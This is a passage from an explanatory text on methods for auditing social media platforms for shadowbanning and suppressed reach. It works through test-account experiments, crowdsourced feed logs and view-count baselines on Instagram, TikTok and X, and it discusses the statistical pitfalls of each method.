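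The reporters did not calculate statistical significance. A chi-squared test, the usual method for such counts, would have put the probability of so large a gap arising by chance at less than one in a trillion, but it assumes independent observations. The 201 posts were not independent, because each tester ran several accounts, usually from the same device and internet address, and the same accounts took part in several experiments. If Instagram had flagged one tester's phone as suspicious, it could have hidden many posts at once.

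The gap itself is convincing, because a suspicious phone would not explain why the same accounts' everyday photos appeared. Its cause is less certain, because the Israeli military had already published nearly all the war photos, and a filter against recycled images might have hidden them whatever they showed. The reporters could have checked this with a *negative control*, a comparison case that the suspected suppression should not affect, such as old official photos of a harbour.

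The auditors found no difference between the two political sides. All the everyday photos from both groups appeared at least once, including those posted after the accounts had shared political content. This is good evidence against a heavy penalty on new accounts that take one side, but the test could have missed a lighter or less consistent one. If Instagram was restricting one in ten accounts that followed Palestinian journalists, there was a 39% chance (0.9^9) that none of the nine such accounts in the test would be restricted. The measure was also lenient, because a photo that Instagram showed on only one day still counted as visible.

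### Why the control accounts mattered

Before the rule-breaking accounts posted spam and insults, all but one of their photos on #markuptest were visible. Two days afterwards, only 24 of 37 (65%) were. On these figures alone, Instagram appeared to have punished the accounts by hiding photos unrelated to the violations.

But visibility had also fallen for accounts outside that experiment, with 54 of their 77 posts (70%) visible. At that rate, the accounts that broke the rules would have had about 26 visible photos instead of 24. The drop was temporary, and 55 of their 57 photos had appeared at least once by the end. The reporters never found out what caused the drop.

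Instagram did hide comments in the experiment. Of the ten spam comments, which included an offer to sell an account, eight were visible to the account that posted them but to no other account, and Instagram sent no notice. The reporters could still see these comments in a logged-out desktop browser. A logged-out stranger, the best observer for a visibility test on Twitter, would therefore have missed the hiding on Instagram.

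Meta, which owns Instagram, acknowledged it could make errors but said that "any implication that we deliberately and systemically suppress a particular voice is false". It attributed users' lost reach on Stories, Instagram's short-lived posts, to a worldwide bug that it said it fixed in October 2023. According to The Markup's *Demoted, Deleted, and Denied*, Meta declined to comment on why the war photos were less likely to appear.

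Meta's denial is compatible with the experiment's results. The reporters found that Instagram hid a type of picture regardless of who posted it, and Instagram publicly says it does not recommend some content that may depict violence. A rule against war imagery would apply to everyone but affect some users more than others. The editor of Dooz, a Palestinian news outlet in the West Bank, told The Markup that her staff avoid posting pictures of Israeli tanks, soldiers and checkpoints because they fear a ban or shadowban.

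Some rules also depend on where a user is. The Markup cites a Wall Street Journal report that Meta normally hid posts that its software rated at least 80% likely to be hostile speech, but lowered the threshold to 40% for parts of the Middle East after the war began. Auditors could detect such a change only if they placed some of their accounts in the region.

### What watching accounts saw in the 2024 election

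Two large audits during the 2024 US presidential campaign used accounts created to watch content. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them. The researchers opened 21 accounts a week for 27 weeks, each on its own phone and set to appear in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts first watched up to 400 videos from channels that supported one party. The researchers had matched these channels with the other party's channels by followers and likes, so that differences in popularity would not favor either group. They then recorded six days of recommendations on the For You page. Of 567 runs, 323 lasted long enough to use.

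Both groups of accounts received more videos that agreed with what they had watched, but the accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.8% more such content than the Democratic ones. The Democratic accounts saw about 7.5% more videos from the opposing side than the Republican accounts did. Videos attacking Democrats were the most likely to reach accounts on the opposing side. Democratic accounts received 27% of the Donald Trump videos shown to partisan accounts, while Republican accounts received 15% of the Kamala Harris videos.

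*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024) describes an experiment with 120 X accounts that ran from early October to mid-November. Thirty accounts followed left-leaning media and politicians, 30 followed right-leaning ones, 30 followed a balanced mix and 30 followed nobody. The researchers collected each account's "For You" feed four times a day and focused on tweets from users the account did not follow. Both partisan groups saw more content from their own side than the balanced accounts did. Among the 20 users X recommended most to the accounts that followed nobody, right-leaning users received 30% of the exposure and left-leaning users 13%, weighted by each tweet's position in the feed.

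### Why unequal exposure is not yet suppression

Both audits are experiments that varied the viewer. Ibrahim and colleagues chose which accounts would watch Republican videos, so they can attribute differences between the feeds to that viewing history. But they did not assign the partisanship of the recommended videos. The Republican videos already differed from the Democratic ones in style, creator and watch time, and any of these could have affected their distribution.

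To test some of these alternatives, the researchers built 48 simulated feeds that picked videos by likes, comments, followers and other public measures of popularity. In TikTok's actual feed, the Republican share of videos exceeded the Democratic share by about 20 percentage points, well above every simulation, and most of the simulations leaned Democratic. So the public popularity counts do not explain the skew. But TikTok also has measures that outsiders never see, such as how soon people swipe away. If viewers of both parties stay longer on attacks against Democrats, a system that predicts viewing time will recommend more of those attacks without any rule about politics.

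A feed also has a limited number of places, so if one side gets more, the other gets fewer. The counts are the same whether the company promoted the first side, demoted the second or did neither. On X, one general rule that could affect the sides unevenly is the priority the company has said it gives to paying subscribers. Ye and colleagues suggest this priority may have boosted political commentators. If more right-leaning commentators subscribe, the feed will lean right.

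The choice of baseline limits what the X audit can say about suppression. Ye and colleagues measured how much more often an author appeared to left-leaning accounts than to balanced ones:

a = [(E_left + 1) / (E_balanced + 1) − 1] × 100%,

where E is the author's weighted number of appearances per 1,000 tweets. An author with a score of 2 among left-leaning accounts and 1 among balanced accounts has a ratio of 3/2, and so counts as amplified by 50%. The balanced accounts' feeds come from the same algorithm, however. If X had halved this author's reach for everyone, so that the scores would otherwise have been 4 and 2, the formula would still report an amplification of 50%.

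The formula also understates reductions for small authors because it adds 1 to both scores. An author who scores 0.2 in the balanced feeds and vanishes from the left-leaning ones gets a ratio of 1/1.2, a reduction of only 17%. These choices make sense for the audit's purpose of comparing what partisans see, but someone looking for hidden suppression would need a different measure.

For tweets from followed accounts, auditors have a better baseline, because Twitter also offered a feed that listed those tweets in order of time. This chronological feed shows which tweets were available, so an auditor can see whether the ranking promotes or demotes them. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2025) compared the two feeds during the 2022 US midterm elections. The ranked feed shifted content slightly to the right for all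 groups of accounts and showed left-leaning accounts less election content, but the choice of whom to follow often mattered more than the algorithm. The chronological feed provides no baseline for recommendations from strangers, which by late 2024 made up more than half of the feed in the X audit for accounts that followed anyone.

Topics that almost disappear from a feed are more suggestive of suppression. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna et al., 2026) assigned eight accounts to each of four topics. The accounts searched for videos on their topic, watched and liked 25 of them, and then used the For You page for up to an hour a day over 15 days. During that time they also liked any cooking videos that appeared. The accounts assigned to US politics received 5,117 videos on their topic, compared with 735 for the flat-earth theory, 126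 for vaccines and six for climate change.

Pecher and colleagues argue that popularity alone cannot explain this, because the leading vaccine and politics hashtags were both widely used. The eight interested accounts received only six climate videos between them in 15 days. TikTok may have a general rule restricting recommendations on subjects that attract misinformation, in which case cooking videos, which also matched the accounts' interests, would have filled the gap. But popular hashtags may still have few videos that hold attention, so the audit suggests topic-wide demotion without establishing it. A posting experiment could test this further by having the same accounts publish similar videos on climate and on an uncontroversial science topic.

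### How quickly the findings age

Even a sound experiment describes a platform only at the time it was run. Mosnar and colleagues repeated parts of two earlier TikTok audits in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after the older of them. The earlier audits had found that following a creator changed a user's recommendations most, but in the repeat, how long a user watched had the strongest effect. The earlier work had also found little extra effect from watching more than three quarters of a video, but in the repeat, accounts that watched a video four times received noticeably more videos on the same subject.

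TikTok's algorithm may have changed since the older audits, but other conditions had changed too. One of the audits had trained accounts on a sports event that was long over, so the researchers had to choose new interests. The published code for that audit lacked essential parts, and the link to the other audit's code no longer worked. Advertisements and live streams had also become more common. The results also depended on how the researchers counted shared hashtags. Under a strict count, videos were far less similar between accounts in different countries than between accounts in the same country. The difference was much smaller when a single matching hashtag was enough. The repeat casts doubt on using old findings to describe the present platform, but it can't show how much of the change came from the algorithm.

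The direction of the political skew has also varied. In January 2026, Pecher and colleagues ran four accounts that liked left-leaning and right-leaning videos equally, and TikTok recommended mostly left-leaning ones, the opposite of the pattern in the 2024 audit. Four accounts are a small sample, and the news at the time may have produced more left-leaning videos. Still, the result is evidence against treating the 2024 skew as a fixed property of TikTok.

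### When the test accounts are the problem

Platforms can distinguish an account that auditors have just opened from one that a person has used for years. The Markup found that Instagram's profile data include a field for accounts that joined recently. If a platform restricts all new accounts equally, the restriction can hide a difference between two groups of them, though it cannot create one. For example, if the platform keeps nine in ten posts by new accounts off a page, whatever they contain, twenty accounts with one post each would have about two visible posts between them. A penalty that halved this number would be impossible to distinguish from chance. A difference found among new accounts may also not apply to established ones, where most complaints come from.

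Accounts that share a phone or an internet address create a different problem, because a platform may recognise them as one operation and penalise them together. This could also explain the drop on #markuptest. The accounts that had broken no rules lost visibility at about the same time as those that had, which would happen if Instagram had linked the accounts and restricted them all because of the offenders. The spam and insults could therefore still have caused the drop, even though the timing seems to suggest otherwise. Ibrahim and colleagues reduced this risk by giving each account its own phone and resetting the phones every week, but they still routed the accounts for each state through a shared server.

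Platforms also look for and remove automated accounts. Of the 567 runs on TikTok in 2024, 244 dropped out, partly because of bans and partly because of lost internet connections. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore paired each Democratic account with a Republican one from the same state and week, and compared equal numbers of recommendations. This balances the amount of data from each side, but if TikTok is more likely to ban accounts that behave in a certain way, the remaining accounts no longer represent the groups that the researchers created. Stricter bot detection ended the data collection soon after the election. In the 2025 repeat, TikTok banned five accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards, but it banned none of the 68 in the later audit of polarising topics.

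An auditor whose account is banned at least knows that something went wrong. But a platform can also leave a suspected bot running and ignore its actions without notice, or, if it recognises an auditor, deliberately treat the account better than those of ordinary users. Mosnar and colleagues checked for ignored actions by requesting their accounts' data under the European Union's data protection law. The records of watched videos matched the accounts' actual viewing almost exactly, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. TikTok's recommendation system may never have used them. If so, the weak effect of likes and follows in the 2025 results would not be evidence of how TikTok responds to real users' likes and follows.

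Likes and follows were also missing from the records of ordinary accounts that used only the website, while those made in the mobile app appeared as expected. The missing records therefore do not prove that TikTok had identified the auditors' accounts as bots. The fault may lie in the website or in how TikTok keeps its records. To test the effect of a like, auditors have to either run their accounts on phones, which takes more equipment and work, or confirm that the platform registered the like before they interpret the result.

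## Logs collected from real users

When auditors record what real people see, they avoid many of the problems that test accounts cause. A volunteer's account may have years of ordinary history, so the platform is unlikely to mistake it for a bot. But the auditors don't choose what the account follows, watches or likes, as they would with a test account.

Many studies use a browser extension, a small program that volunteers add to Chrome or Firefox. It reads the page as it loads and stores each post's author, identifier and place in the feed. Screenshots need no special software and work on phones, but someone has to transcribe them. People who suspect suppression will also probably take more screenshots on days when something looks wrong. Volunteers can also request an export, a copy of the platform's records about them, which European data protection law entitles them to. TikTok's export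 includes a history of the videos a user has watched, but doesn't list the ones TikTok could have shown and didn't.

### From consent to a table of posts

Suppose researchers want to know whether users of Mara's platform see fewer posts about rent than the accounts they follow publish. They first tell volunteers what the extension will record and who will have access to the data, then ask for consent. Volunteers may also answer questions about their age and politics. The extension then records what appears in each feed. Meanwhile, the researchers list the accounts each volunteer follows and collect everything those accounts publish, usually through an API, an interface the platform offers to other programs. They label these available posts by topic and match them to the recorded feeds.

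For Ben, a hypothetical volunteer who follows Mara, the table might begin like this:

| Author | Topic | Published | Times shown | Highest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | Rent | Monday, 09:10 | 0 | none |
| Bakery | Food | Monday, 12:30 | 2 | 3 |
| Tenants' union | Rent | Monday, 18:05 | 1 | 11 |
| Football club | Sport | Monday, 19:40 | 1 | 1 |

The first row records a post that Ben's feed left out.

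### Comparing available posts with shown posts

Over two weeks, the accounts Ben follows publish 200 posts, of which 40, or 20%, are about rent. His feed shows him 80 of the 200, and only eight of those, or 10%, are about rent. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, express such a gap as a percentage:

a(G) = [(shown_G / published_G) / (shown_F / published_F) − 1] × 100%.

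F is all the accounts a person follows, and G is the accounts or posts of interest. Ben's feed showed 8 of the 40 rent posts (20%) and 80 of all 200 posts (40%), so the result is (0.2/0.4 − 1) × 100%, or −50%. A random selection of 80 posts would include about 16 on rent, and the chance of it including eight or fewer is less than 1%. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but there are several other possible explanations besides suppression.

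Ben may scroll past posts about rent, and the ranking system may have learned to predict this. The posts may also be hours old by the time he sees the site, if tenants' groups publish in the morning and he logs on at night. In the Twitter audit, three quarters of the content in volunteers' feeds was less than 12 hours old. Perhaps 30 of the 40 rent posts come from one account, and the platform limits how often any author appears. The log may also be incomplete if Ben reads about rent on his phone, because the extension records only his computer.

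The researchers can use the table to test some of these explanations. They can compare rent posts with other posts published at the same hours by authors who post about as often, and check whether the gap also appears for volunteers who regularly like posts about rent. If it does, lack of interest becomes a weaker explanation. A general rule against outside links could still produce the gap, since many of the rent posts link to a petition.

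### Bare skin on Instagram

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated systems, applied this comparison to Instagram in 2020. Kayser-Bril reports in *Undress or fail* that 26 volunteers installed a browser extension and followed some of a group of 37 professional creators from 12 countries. The extension opened Instagram's homepage at regular intervals and recorded which posts appeared at the top. The creators published 1,737 posts between February and May. Image-recognition software classed 21% of them as showing women in bikinis or underwear, or bare-chested men. These made up 30% of the creators' posts that appeared in the volunteers' feeds.

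Posts with food or landscapes were about 60% less likely to appear. Some of this drop follows from the limited space in a feed. If the share of bare-skin posts rises from 21% to 30%, the share of all other posts falls from 79% to 70%, a loss of about 11%. Food and landscape posts lost far more than that, so a food blogger would have had grounds to complain of reduced reach, whether or not Instagram had a rule about food.

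Facebook, which owned Instagram, called the research flawed and said it ranked posts by the interests users had shown, "not on arbitrary factors like the presence of swimwear". The volunteers may have preferred these pictures. Kayser-Bril countered with a Facebook patent, published in 2015, for a method that could predict a picture's engagement using the "state of undress" of the people in it and the past behaviour of all users. The patent is not evidence that Instagram used the method. Both sides could be right, because a system that predicts engagement could favour swimwear without a specific rule about it.

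A more serious problem is that the study's significance test treated every encounter with a post as a separate observation, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Schacht's (2020) data analysis for *Undress or fail* counted 3,177 encounters with only 549 different posts, and very few volunteers supplied a large share of the data.

Combining the volunteers' data could also create a gap between the posts available and the posts encountered, even if Instagram picked posts at random. Suppose one creator shows swimwear in half of her posts, another never does, and both publish equally often. Swimwear then makes up 25% of the available posts. If 90% of the recorded encounters come from a volunteer who follows only the first creator, and the rest from one who follows only the second, swimwear will make up about 45% of the encounters. Schacht recognised this risk and also compared each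 volunteer's feed with posts from the accounts that person followed. About two thirds of the volunteers with enough data showed the overall pattern. This supports the finding for that small group, but not an estimate for Instagram as a whole.

### An audit of French Twitter feeds

Bouchaud and colleagues studied the Twitter feeds of 463 volunteers in March and early April 2023. They recruited the volunteers through newspaper articles, radio broadcasts and Twitter advertisements, and promised each one a report on the political diversity of their feed. A browser extension recorded the tweets that appeared on volunteers' computers, and the researchers used Twitter's API to find out what the followed accounts had published. They excluded tweets from accounts the volunteer didn't follow, about 37% of the feed, from the comparison because these tweets have no neutral baseline.

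Tweets from accounts with fewer than 576 followers appeared about twice as often as their share of published tweets would predict. Tweets from accounts that posted more than ten times a day appeared 22% less often. Someone who posts that often could mistake this for a penalty on their own account, though it affected frequent posters as a group.

Recruiting volunteers with different political views helps distinguish personalisation from a restriction applied to everyone. Left and centre-left volunteers saw 31% fewer tweets from the right-leaning accounts they followed than those accounts' share of published tweets would predict. If Twitter had restricted the right for everyone, right-leaning volunteers should have seen a similar reduction. But the 33 centre-right volunteers saw 88% more tweets from accounts further to the right than those accounts' share would predict (95% confidence interval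 31% to 168%). Personalisation fits these two results better than a restriction on the right, although it does not explain why the centre-right volunteers saw 24% fewer tweets from accounts that shared their own leaning.

Tweets with no likes appeared 88% less often than expected. The algorithm may penalize unpopular tweets, but low reach may also have caused the lack of likes. Bouchaud and colleagues measured engagement weeks after publication, and a tweet that few people see has little chance of being liked.

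### Two feeds for the same person

Researchers can control for timing and for the choice of accounts by collecting a ranked feed and a chronological feed from the same person at the same moment. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Their browser extension copied the top of the ranked feed while a screen cover kept the user from reading it. At the same time, an API request fetched the latest tweets from the accounts the user followed. The main analysis compared the first ten tweets from each feed.

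Differences between the two feeds may still reflect the user's preferences. Milli and colleagues point out that someone may follow an account but want only its more emotional tweets, and have no way to tell Twitter so. They therefore showed participants the tweets from both feeds in random order and asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these. Participants did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm had selected. If Mara's followers said they wanted her posts about rent and the ranked feed still omitted those posts, a bored audience would be a less convincing explanation, though still possible, because people don't always click on what they say they want. The comparison would also miss any suppression that removed her posts from both feeds.

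*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) analysed the same data by account. Because three quarters of the participants leaned left, the researchers matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. Right-leaning accounts gained visibility in the ranked feed, while left-leaning accounts lost it. Elon Musk, who owned Twitter by then, appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of the 376 participants and in the ranked feeds of 179.

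Accounts gained more visibility if they posted agitating content or if Musk replied to or retweeted them, while accounts verified under Twitter's old system lost visibility. When Efstratiou and colleagues controlled for posting style, verification and attention from Musk, the gains of the right-leaning accounts disappeared. This suggests that the gains came from a general rule with uneven effects more than from a preference for right-wing politics. These findings are correlations, and the researchers could not establish why accounts that Musk engaged with gained reach.

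### Who volunteers, and what their logs leave out

A large donation project before Germany's federal election in February 2025 used data exports instead of an extension. Volunteers downloaded their TikTok records, uploaded them anonymously, and in return received a personalised analysis of their feed from the University of Zurich and its partners. According to Snurb (2025), a blog that covered a conference talk on the project, such studies often lose many participants, and this one recruited through media coverage instead of paying a panel company.

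*Political content and news exposure of German TikTok users* (Wedel, Pfiffner and colleagues, 2026) analysed the watch histories of 624 participants. Political content averaged 5% of the videos over the two months before the election. Most of it matched the participants' stated preferences, and the researchers found no clear evidence that TikTok favoured extreme political content unevenly. This is useful evidence about what these people saw, but weaker evidence about suppression, because a watch history doesn't record which posts were available. If TikTok had withheld half of the videos about rent, the history would contain fewer of them but wouldn't show that any had been withheld.

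The volunteers also differed from the electorate. The University of Zurich's *Political content on tiktok* (2025) describes 681 donors to the project, most of whom said they had voted for the Greens or the Left. Even under a neutral algorithm, their combined feeds would probably contain a lot of left-wing content. Comparing the posts available to each person with the posts they were shown reduces this problem, since each volunteer serves as their own baseline. But it cannot detect a restriction that affects people who never volunteer. Bouchaud and colleagues, for instance, had too few far-right participants to analyse that group.

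Extensions on computers also miss most of what people do on phones. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) write in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* that around two thirds of TikTok's traffic is mobile, and that nobody outside the company knows whether the website and the app behave alike. According to SIDN's *Help AlgorithmWatch map Instagram's political impact*, AlgorithmWatch's extension recorded only the desktop version of Instagram and did not collect Stories. Exports can include viewing on phones, but auditors then rely on the company they are auditing to compile the records correctly.

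A study with hundreds of volunteers may still have almost no data on a particular author. The 463 people in the French audit together followed 182,000 different accounts, but only 42,000 of those had two or more followers in the group. Suppose ten volunteers follow Mara, which would be unusually many, and she publishes six videos during the study. There are then 60 chances for a video to appear in a follower's feed. If videos normally appear in one out of eight cases, which is close to the average in Schacht's data, the log should contain seven or eight appearances. If the platform halved her reach, the expected number would be about four. But even without a restriction, the log would contain four or fewer about 12% of the time. Crowdsourced logs are therefore much better suited to studying topics and large groups of accounts than to checking one person's complaint.

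Collecting more data increases the risk to privacy, because a feed contains posts by friends who never agreed to take part. Facebook claimed that AlgorithmWatch's project broke European data protection law. Engadget's *Researchers shut down Instagram study following backlash from Facebook* quotes the group's reply that volunteers were only accessing and sharing their own feeds. That reply does not fully address the friends' interests, but the extension limited the risk by sending data only when a post came from one of the monitored professional accounts. AlgorithmWatch ended the project after threats from Facebook. Privacy rules also affect how well others can check a result. Milli and colleagues released data that another team could reanalyse by account, whereas Bouchaud and colleagues offer only aggregated data on request.

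### Creators who test each other's suspicions

Creators also collect evidence together without researchers, a practice the University of Michigan team calls collaborative algorithm investigation. Delmonaco, Mayworm and colleagues (2024) learned of it by surveying and interviewing users of different races, genders and sexual orientations. Kojah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dialing it Back*, followed eight marginalised creators through diaries and interviews and found that this cooperation took unpaid work and did not remove their uncertainty.

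Groups of users can find real problems, as readers did when they noticed that X was delaying some outside links. They can also reject bad theories. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) describes users who suspected that Twitter's software cropped photos to show Mitch McConnell rather than Barack Obama because McConnell's tie was red and Obama's was blue. They swapped the colours of the ties and changed nothing else, so the test isolated the effect of colour. The result did not support the theory.

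Comparing drops in engagement is much less informative. Tech Policy Press' *Pro-Abortion, Anti-Abortion Activists Have One Thing in Common* reports that activists on both sides of the abortion debate distrust the platforms, and that anti-abortion activists often take a sudden drop as confirmation of a shadowban. If members of a group share only their drops, they will accumulate examples even if the platform has suppressed nothing.

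Reddit users have a rare way to check whether they are shadowbanned: they can post in a forum where a bot tells them. Suchow, Burton and Ashrafimoghari (2023), in *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories*, counted 94,173 such checks over a decade and found that only 3.4% came from shadowbanned users. The other 96.6% include more than mistaken suspicions, since people could post out of curiosity, and an account can pass the check even though moderators have silently removed some of its posts. Still, the figure is a strong reason to run a direct test before believing a suspicion. In a survey of 500 people who had used the forum, 16% said they suspected a ban because they got less engagement than expected, which was the most common reason.

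Mara and her colleagues could strengthen their evidence by choosing the posts before anyone looks at the view counts. They might take ten new posts that link to the tenants' petition and ten by the same authors that link to other sites. People who do not follow the authors or know which posts the group suspects would then search for all 20 and record every result with the time and device. If the searchers could not find six of the petition posts but only one of the others, a gap at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The group could then repeat the test with new posts and authors, and publish the result even if the gap disappeared.

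## Estimating lost reach from public view counts

A search by strangers can reveal that a post is hidden, but it can miss reach throttling, in which a post remains easy to find but loses much of its audience. Outsiders often look for throttling in public view counts, which they can collect for thousands of posts without recruiting volunteers or running test accounts.

If a platform throttled Mara's videos, her lost reach is the difference between the views she would otherwise have had and the 5,000 she got. Outsiders can see only the second number, so researchers have to estimate the first from a baseline. They can use the account's own past, similar accounts, topics that the suspected measure should not affect, or a model's prediction. The choice of baseline can change the result. Compared with her old average of 10,000, Mara has lost half her reach. But if every other channel about housing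 also lost half its views that month, she has done no worse than expected.

### The account's own past

When creators notice a drop in views, most use their own earlier counts as the baseline. This keeps the author, subject and style the same, but it assumes that nothing else changed between the two periods, which is rarely true for more than a few weeks.

Researchers can at least find out when the change happened. One common method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up how far each observation lies from the average:

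S_t = S_(t−1) + (x_t − x̄),

where x_t is the number of views in week t, x̄ is the average over the whole period, and the sum starts at zero. If Mara's videos averaged 10,000 views for three weeks and 5,000 for the next three, the overall average is 7,500. The sum climbs to 2,500, 5,000 and 7,500, then falls back to 5,000, 2,500 and zero. It peaks in the third week, so her views dropped after that week.

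A precise date helps because researchers can compare it with known events. But even a series of pure noise has a peak somewhere, so they also have to check whether the peak is higher than the same numbers would produce when shuffled. Even a real change point gives only the date of a change, not its cause.

### Similar accounts

Comparing an account with others over the same period controls for events that affect them all, but the accounts may have very different audiences. Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing The Secret Power*, tried to correct for this by dividing each tweet's views by its author's follower count. They applied this measure, which they call the p-score, to more than 40 million tweets about the war in Ukraine and the 2024 US election.

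Links made the largest difference. In the Ukraine data, the median p-score was 0.246 for tweets without a link and 0.033 for tweets that linked to a news outlet. At those rates, an author with 10,000 followers would get about 2,460 views without a link and 330 with a news link. The medians were closer in the election data, at 0.056 and 0.012. Neither the political leaning nor the reliability of the linked outlets had a consistent effect, so the pattern looks like a general rule against links.

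However, these medians pool tweets from different authors, and people who post many links may differ from people who post few. In the election data, one account averaged 38 tweets a day, 97.5% of them with links. Followers may ignore such an account whatever the algorithm does. Comparing each author's tweets with and without links would remove this explanation. Still, a gap this large in two separate datasets makes a link penalty plausible.

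The p-score is less reliable for comparing two particular accounts. The Kyiv Independent, a Ukrainian news outlet, had a median p-score of 0.084, about twelve times that of RT.com, the site of a Russian state broadcaster. Donald Trump's was about four times Kamala Harris's. X may have treated these accounts differently, but such gaps can also arise without any intervention, because some accounts have many inactive followers and others get most of their views from non-followers.

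Galeazzi and colleagues found no systematic penalty on particular topics or communities. But in the Ukraine data, the topic medians ranged from 0.072 for criticism of US military support to 0.143 for reports on the war. This twofold difference is as large as Mara's loss, so the result is better evidence against a severe topic penalty than against a moderate one. Ibrahim and Girmay recorded TikTok view counts hourly in 2026 and found no evidence of a moderate or large gap in reach between accounts on opposing sides.

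### Topics that should not be affected

If people suspect a platform of suppressing politics, researchers can use recipes as a negative control. They measure how much the views of each topic changed and compare the two changes. This is called *difference-in-differences*. On a logarithmic scale, the estimate is

δ = [ln(P_after) − ln(P_before)] − [ln(C_after) − ln(C_before)],

where P is the number of views of political videos and C is the number of views of the comparison topic. Raising e to the power δ turns the result into a ratio between the views that politics received and the views it would have received if it had changed in step with the comparison topic.

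Suppose political videos fall from 100,000 views a day to 20,000, while recipe videos fall from 50,000 to 10,000 over the same days. Both topics keep a fifth of their views, and the natural logarithm of one fifth is −1.61, so δ = −1.61 − (−1.61) = 0. The ratio is 1, and no effect specific to politics remains. If political videos had fallen to 10,000 instead, δ would be −0.69 and the ratio 0.5, so politics would have received half the views expected from the change in recipe views.

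The logarithms matter because the topics start at different levels. In the first example, politics lost 80,000 views and recipes lost 40,000. Subtracting the raw numbers would make it look as if politics had lost an extra 40,000 views, although both topics shrank by the same proportion.

The method assumes parallel trends. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026), a study of a change to likes on X, describes this as the assumption that the difference between the two groups "would have evolved similarly over time" without the intervention. Researchers cannot observe this directly, but they can check whether the topics' view counts rose and fell together in the weeks before the change. Those for politics and recipes often don't, because elections raise interest in politics and holidays raise interest in recipes.

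The comparison topic must also be unaffected by the suppression, which is hard to guarantee in a feed with limited space. If a platform halves the views of political videos and fills the freed slots with recipes, recipe views might rise by 25%. The ratio would then be 0.5/1.25, or 0.4, and researchers would report a loss of 60% when the true loss was 50%.

### TikTok after its change of ownership

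On 22 January 2026, TikTok announced that US investors, including Oracle, were taking majority ownership of its American business. Oracle is led by Larry Ellison, an ally of President Trump. Users soon accused the new owners of censorship. According to NHPR's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026), many downloaded alternative apps, and California's governor called for an investigation.

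In *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (Good Authority, 2026), the political scientist Benjamin Guinaudeau and seven co-authors examined the accusations against TikTok. Some users claimed that they could not post videos critical of Trump or of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), or that such videos got no views. Others claimed that TikTok was suppressing videos about Alex Pretti, a protester who had died in a shooting in Minneapolis. Some also complained that the For You feed suddenly contained much less politics.

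The researchers analysed more than 100,000 public videos. They tracked how many new ones mentioned ICE, Pretti, Renee Good (a woman an ICE agent had killed that month), "trump" or "epstein". For comparison, they also tracked "recipe" and "oscar". On 25 January, new posts on all these topics fell to almost zero. Mentions of ICE, Pretti and Good recovered about 24 hours later. Total views of political and non-political videos also fell sharply, then began to recover.

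Videos about ICE almost disappeared three days after the ownership change, but recipe videos collapsed too, which makes a political filter a poor explanation. A plot of only the ICE videos would not have shown this. TikTok blamed a server outage in the United States, and the timing fits. Users reported the outage at about 4 a.m. Eastern time on 25 January, while a winter storm was causing power cuts across the mid-Atlantic and the South. Oracle has three data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, which was in the storm's path.

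The analysis does not exclude smaller interventions. Guinaudeau and his co-authors point out that TikTok could have hidden a few posts without visibly changing the totals. They could also have missed a restriction that applied only to posts with a certain stance, because a search for "trump" finds both his critics and his supporters. If critical videos normally get half of the views on that topic and TikTok cut their views by a fifth, the topic's total would fall by only 10%. The researchers could not see private posts or messages, so they could not test the claim that TikTok blocked the word "epstein" in private chats. They also could not rule out censorship of keywords they had not chosen. To test the complaint about the For You feed, they would have needed records of what individual users were shown.

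Changes in the news during those days could have concealed a moderate cut in reach. If public interest in ICE doubled while TikTok halved the reach of videos about it, views of those videos would stay level, as would views of recipe videos, and difference-in-differences would show no effect. Videos about Pretti are even harder to assess because there was no baseline level of interest in him before his death. TikTok said it had not changed its algorithm since the new investors took over. Guinaudeau told NPR that outsiders could detect a massive change, such as the removal of all political content, but that subtle changes were "nearly impossible to detect" with the data available.

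### Hashtags on TikTok and Instagram

Researchers can also use a second platform as the baseline. The Network Contagion Research Institute's *A Tik-Tok-ing Timebomb* (2023) did this to investigate whether TikTok, then wholly owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, suppressed topics that the Chinese government dislikes. For each of about 60 hashtags, analysts divided the number of posts on Instagram by the number on TikTok. They expected ratios of about 1.5 to 2 because Instagram had more users.

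Hashtags about popular culture and US politics averaged close to this, at 2.2 and 2.6. The ratio was 11.1 for hashtags about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, 15.3 for Taiwan and 37.7 for Tibet. It was also high for hashtags supporting Ukraine (8.5) and Israel (6.2). But hashtags supporting Kashmir had over 600 times as many posts on TikTok as on Instagram. The institute concluded that there was "a strong possibility" that TikTok promoted or demoted content according to the Chinese government's interests.

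Critics pointed to hashtags unrelated to China. Reason's *The Big Flaws in That Study Suggesting That China Manipulates TikTok Topics* picked several from the institute's comparison groups. Instagram had 19.4 posts tagged #Potus (President of the United States) for each one on TikTok, a higher ratio than for hashtags about the Uyghurs or Taiwan. The ratio was 6.8 for #ProLife, 3.8 for #HarryStyles and 0.6 for #Trump2024. If a high ratio were enough to show suppression, TikTok would also have been suppressing mentions of the US presidency.

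These examples show that the ratio for a single hashtag varies widely for ordinary reasons. The high ratios across a whole series of topics sensitive to China may still be unusual, because the combined ratio for a group of hashtags usually varies less than the ratio for one. To find out, someone would have to calculate the ratio for many unrelated groups of similar size and see how often it exceeds 11.

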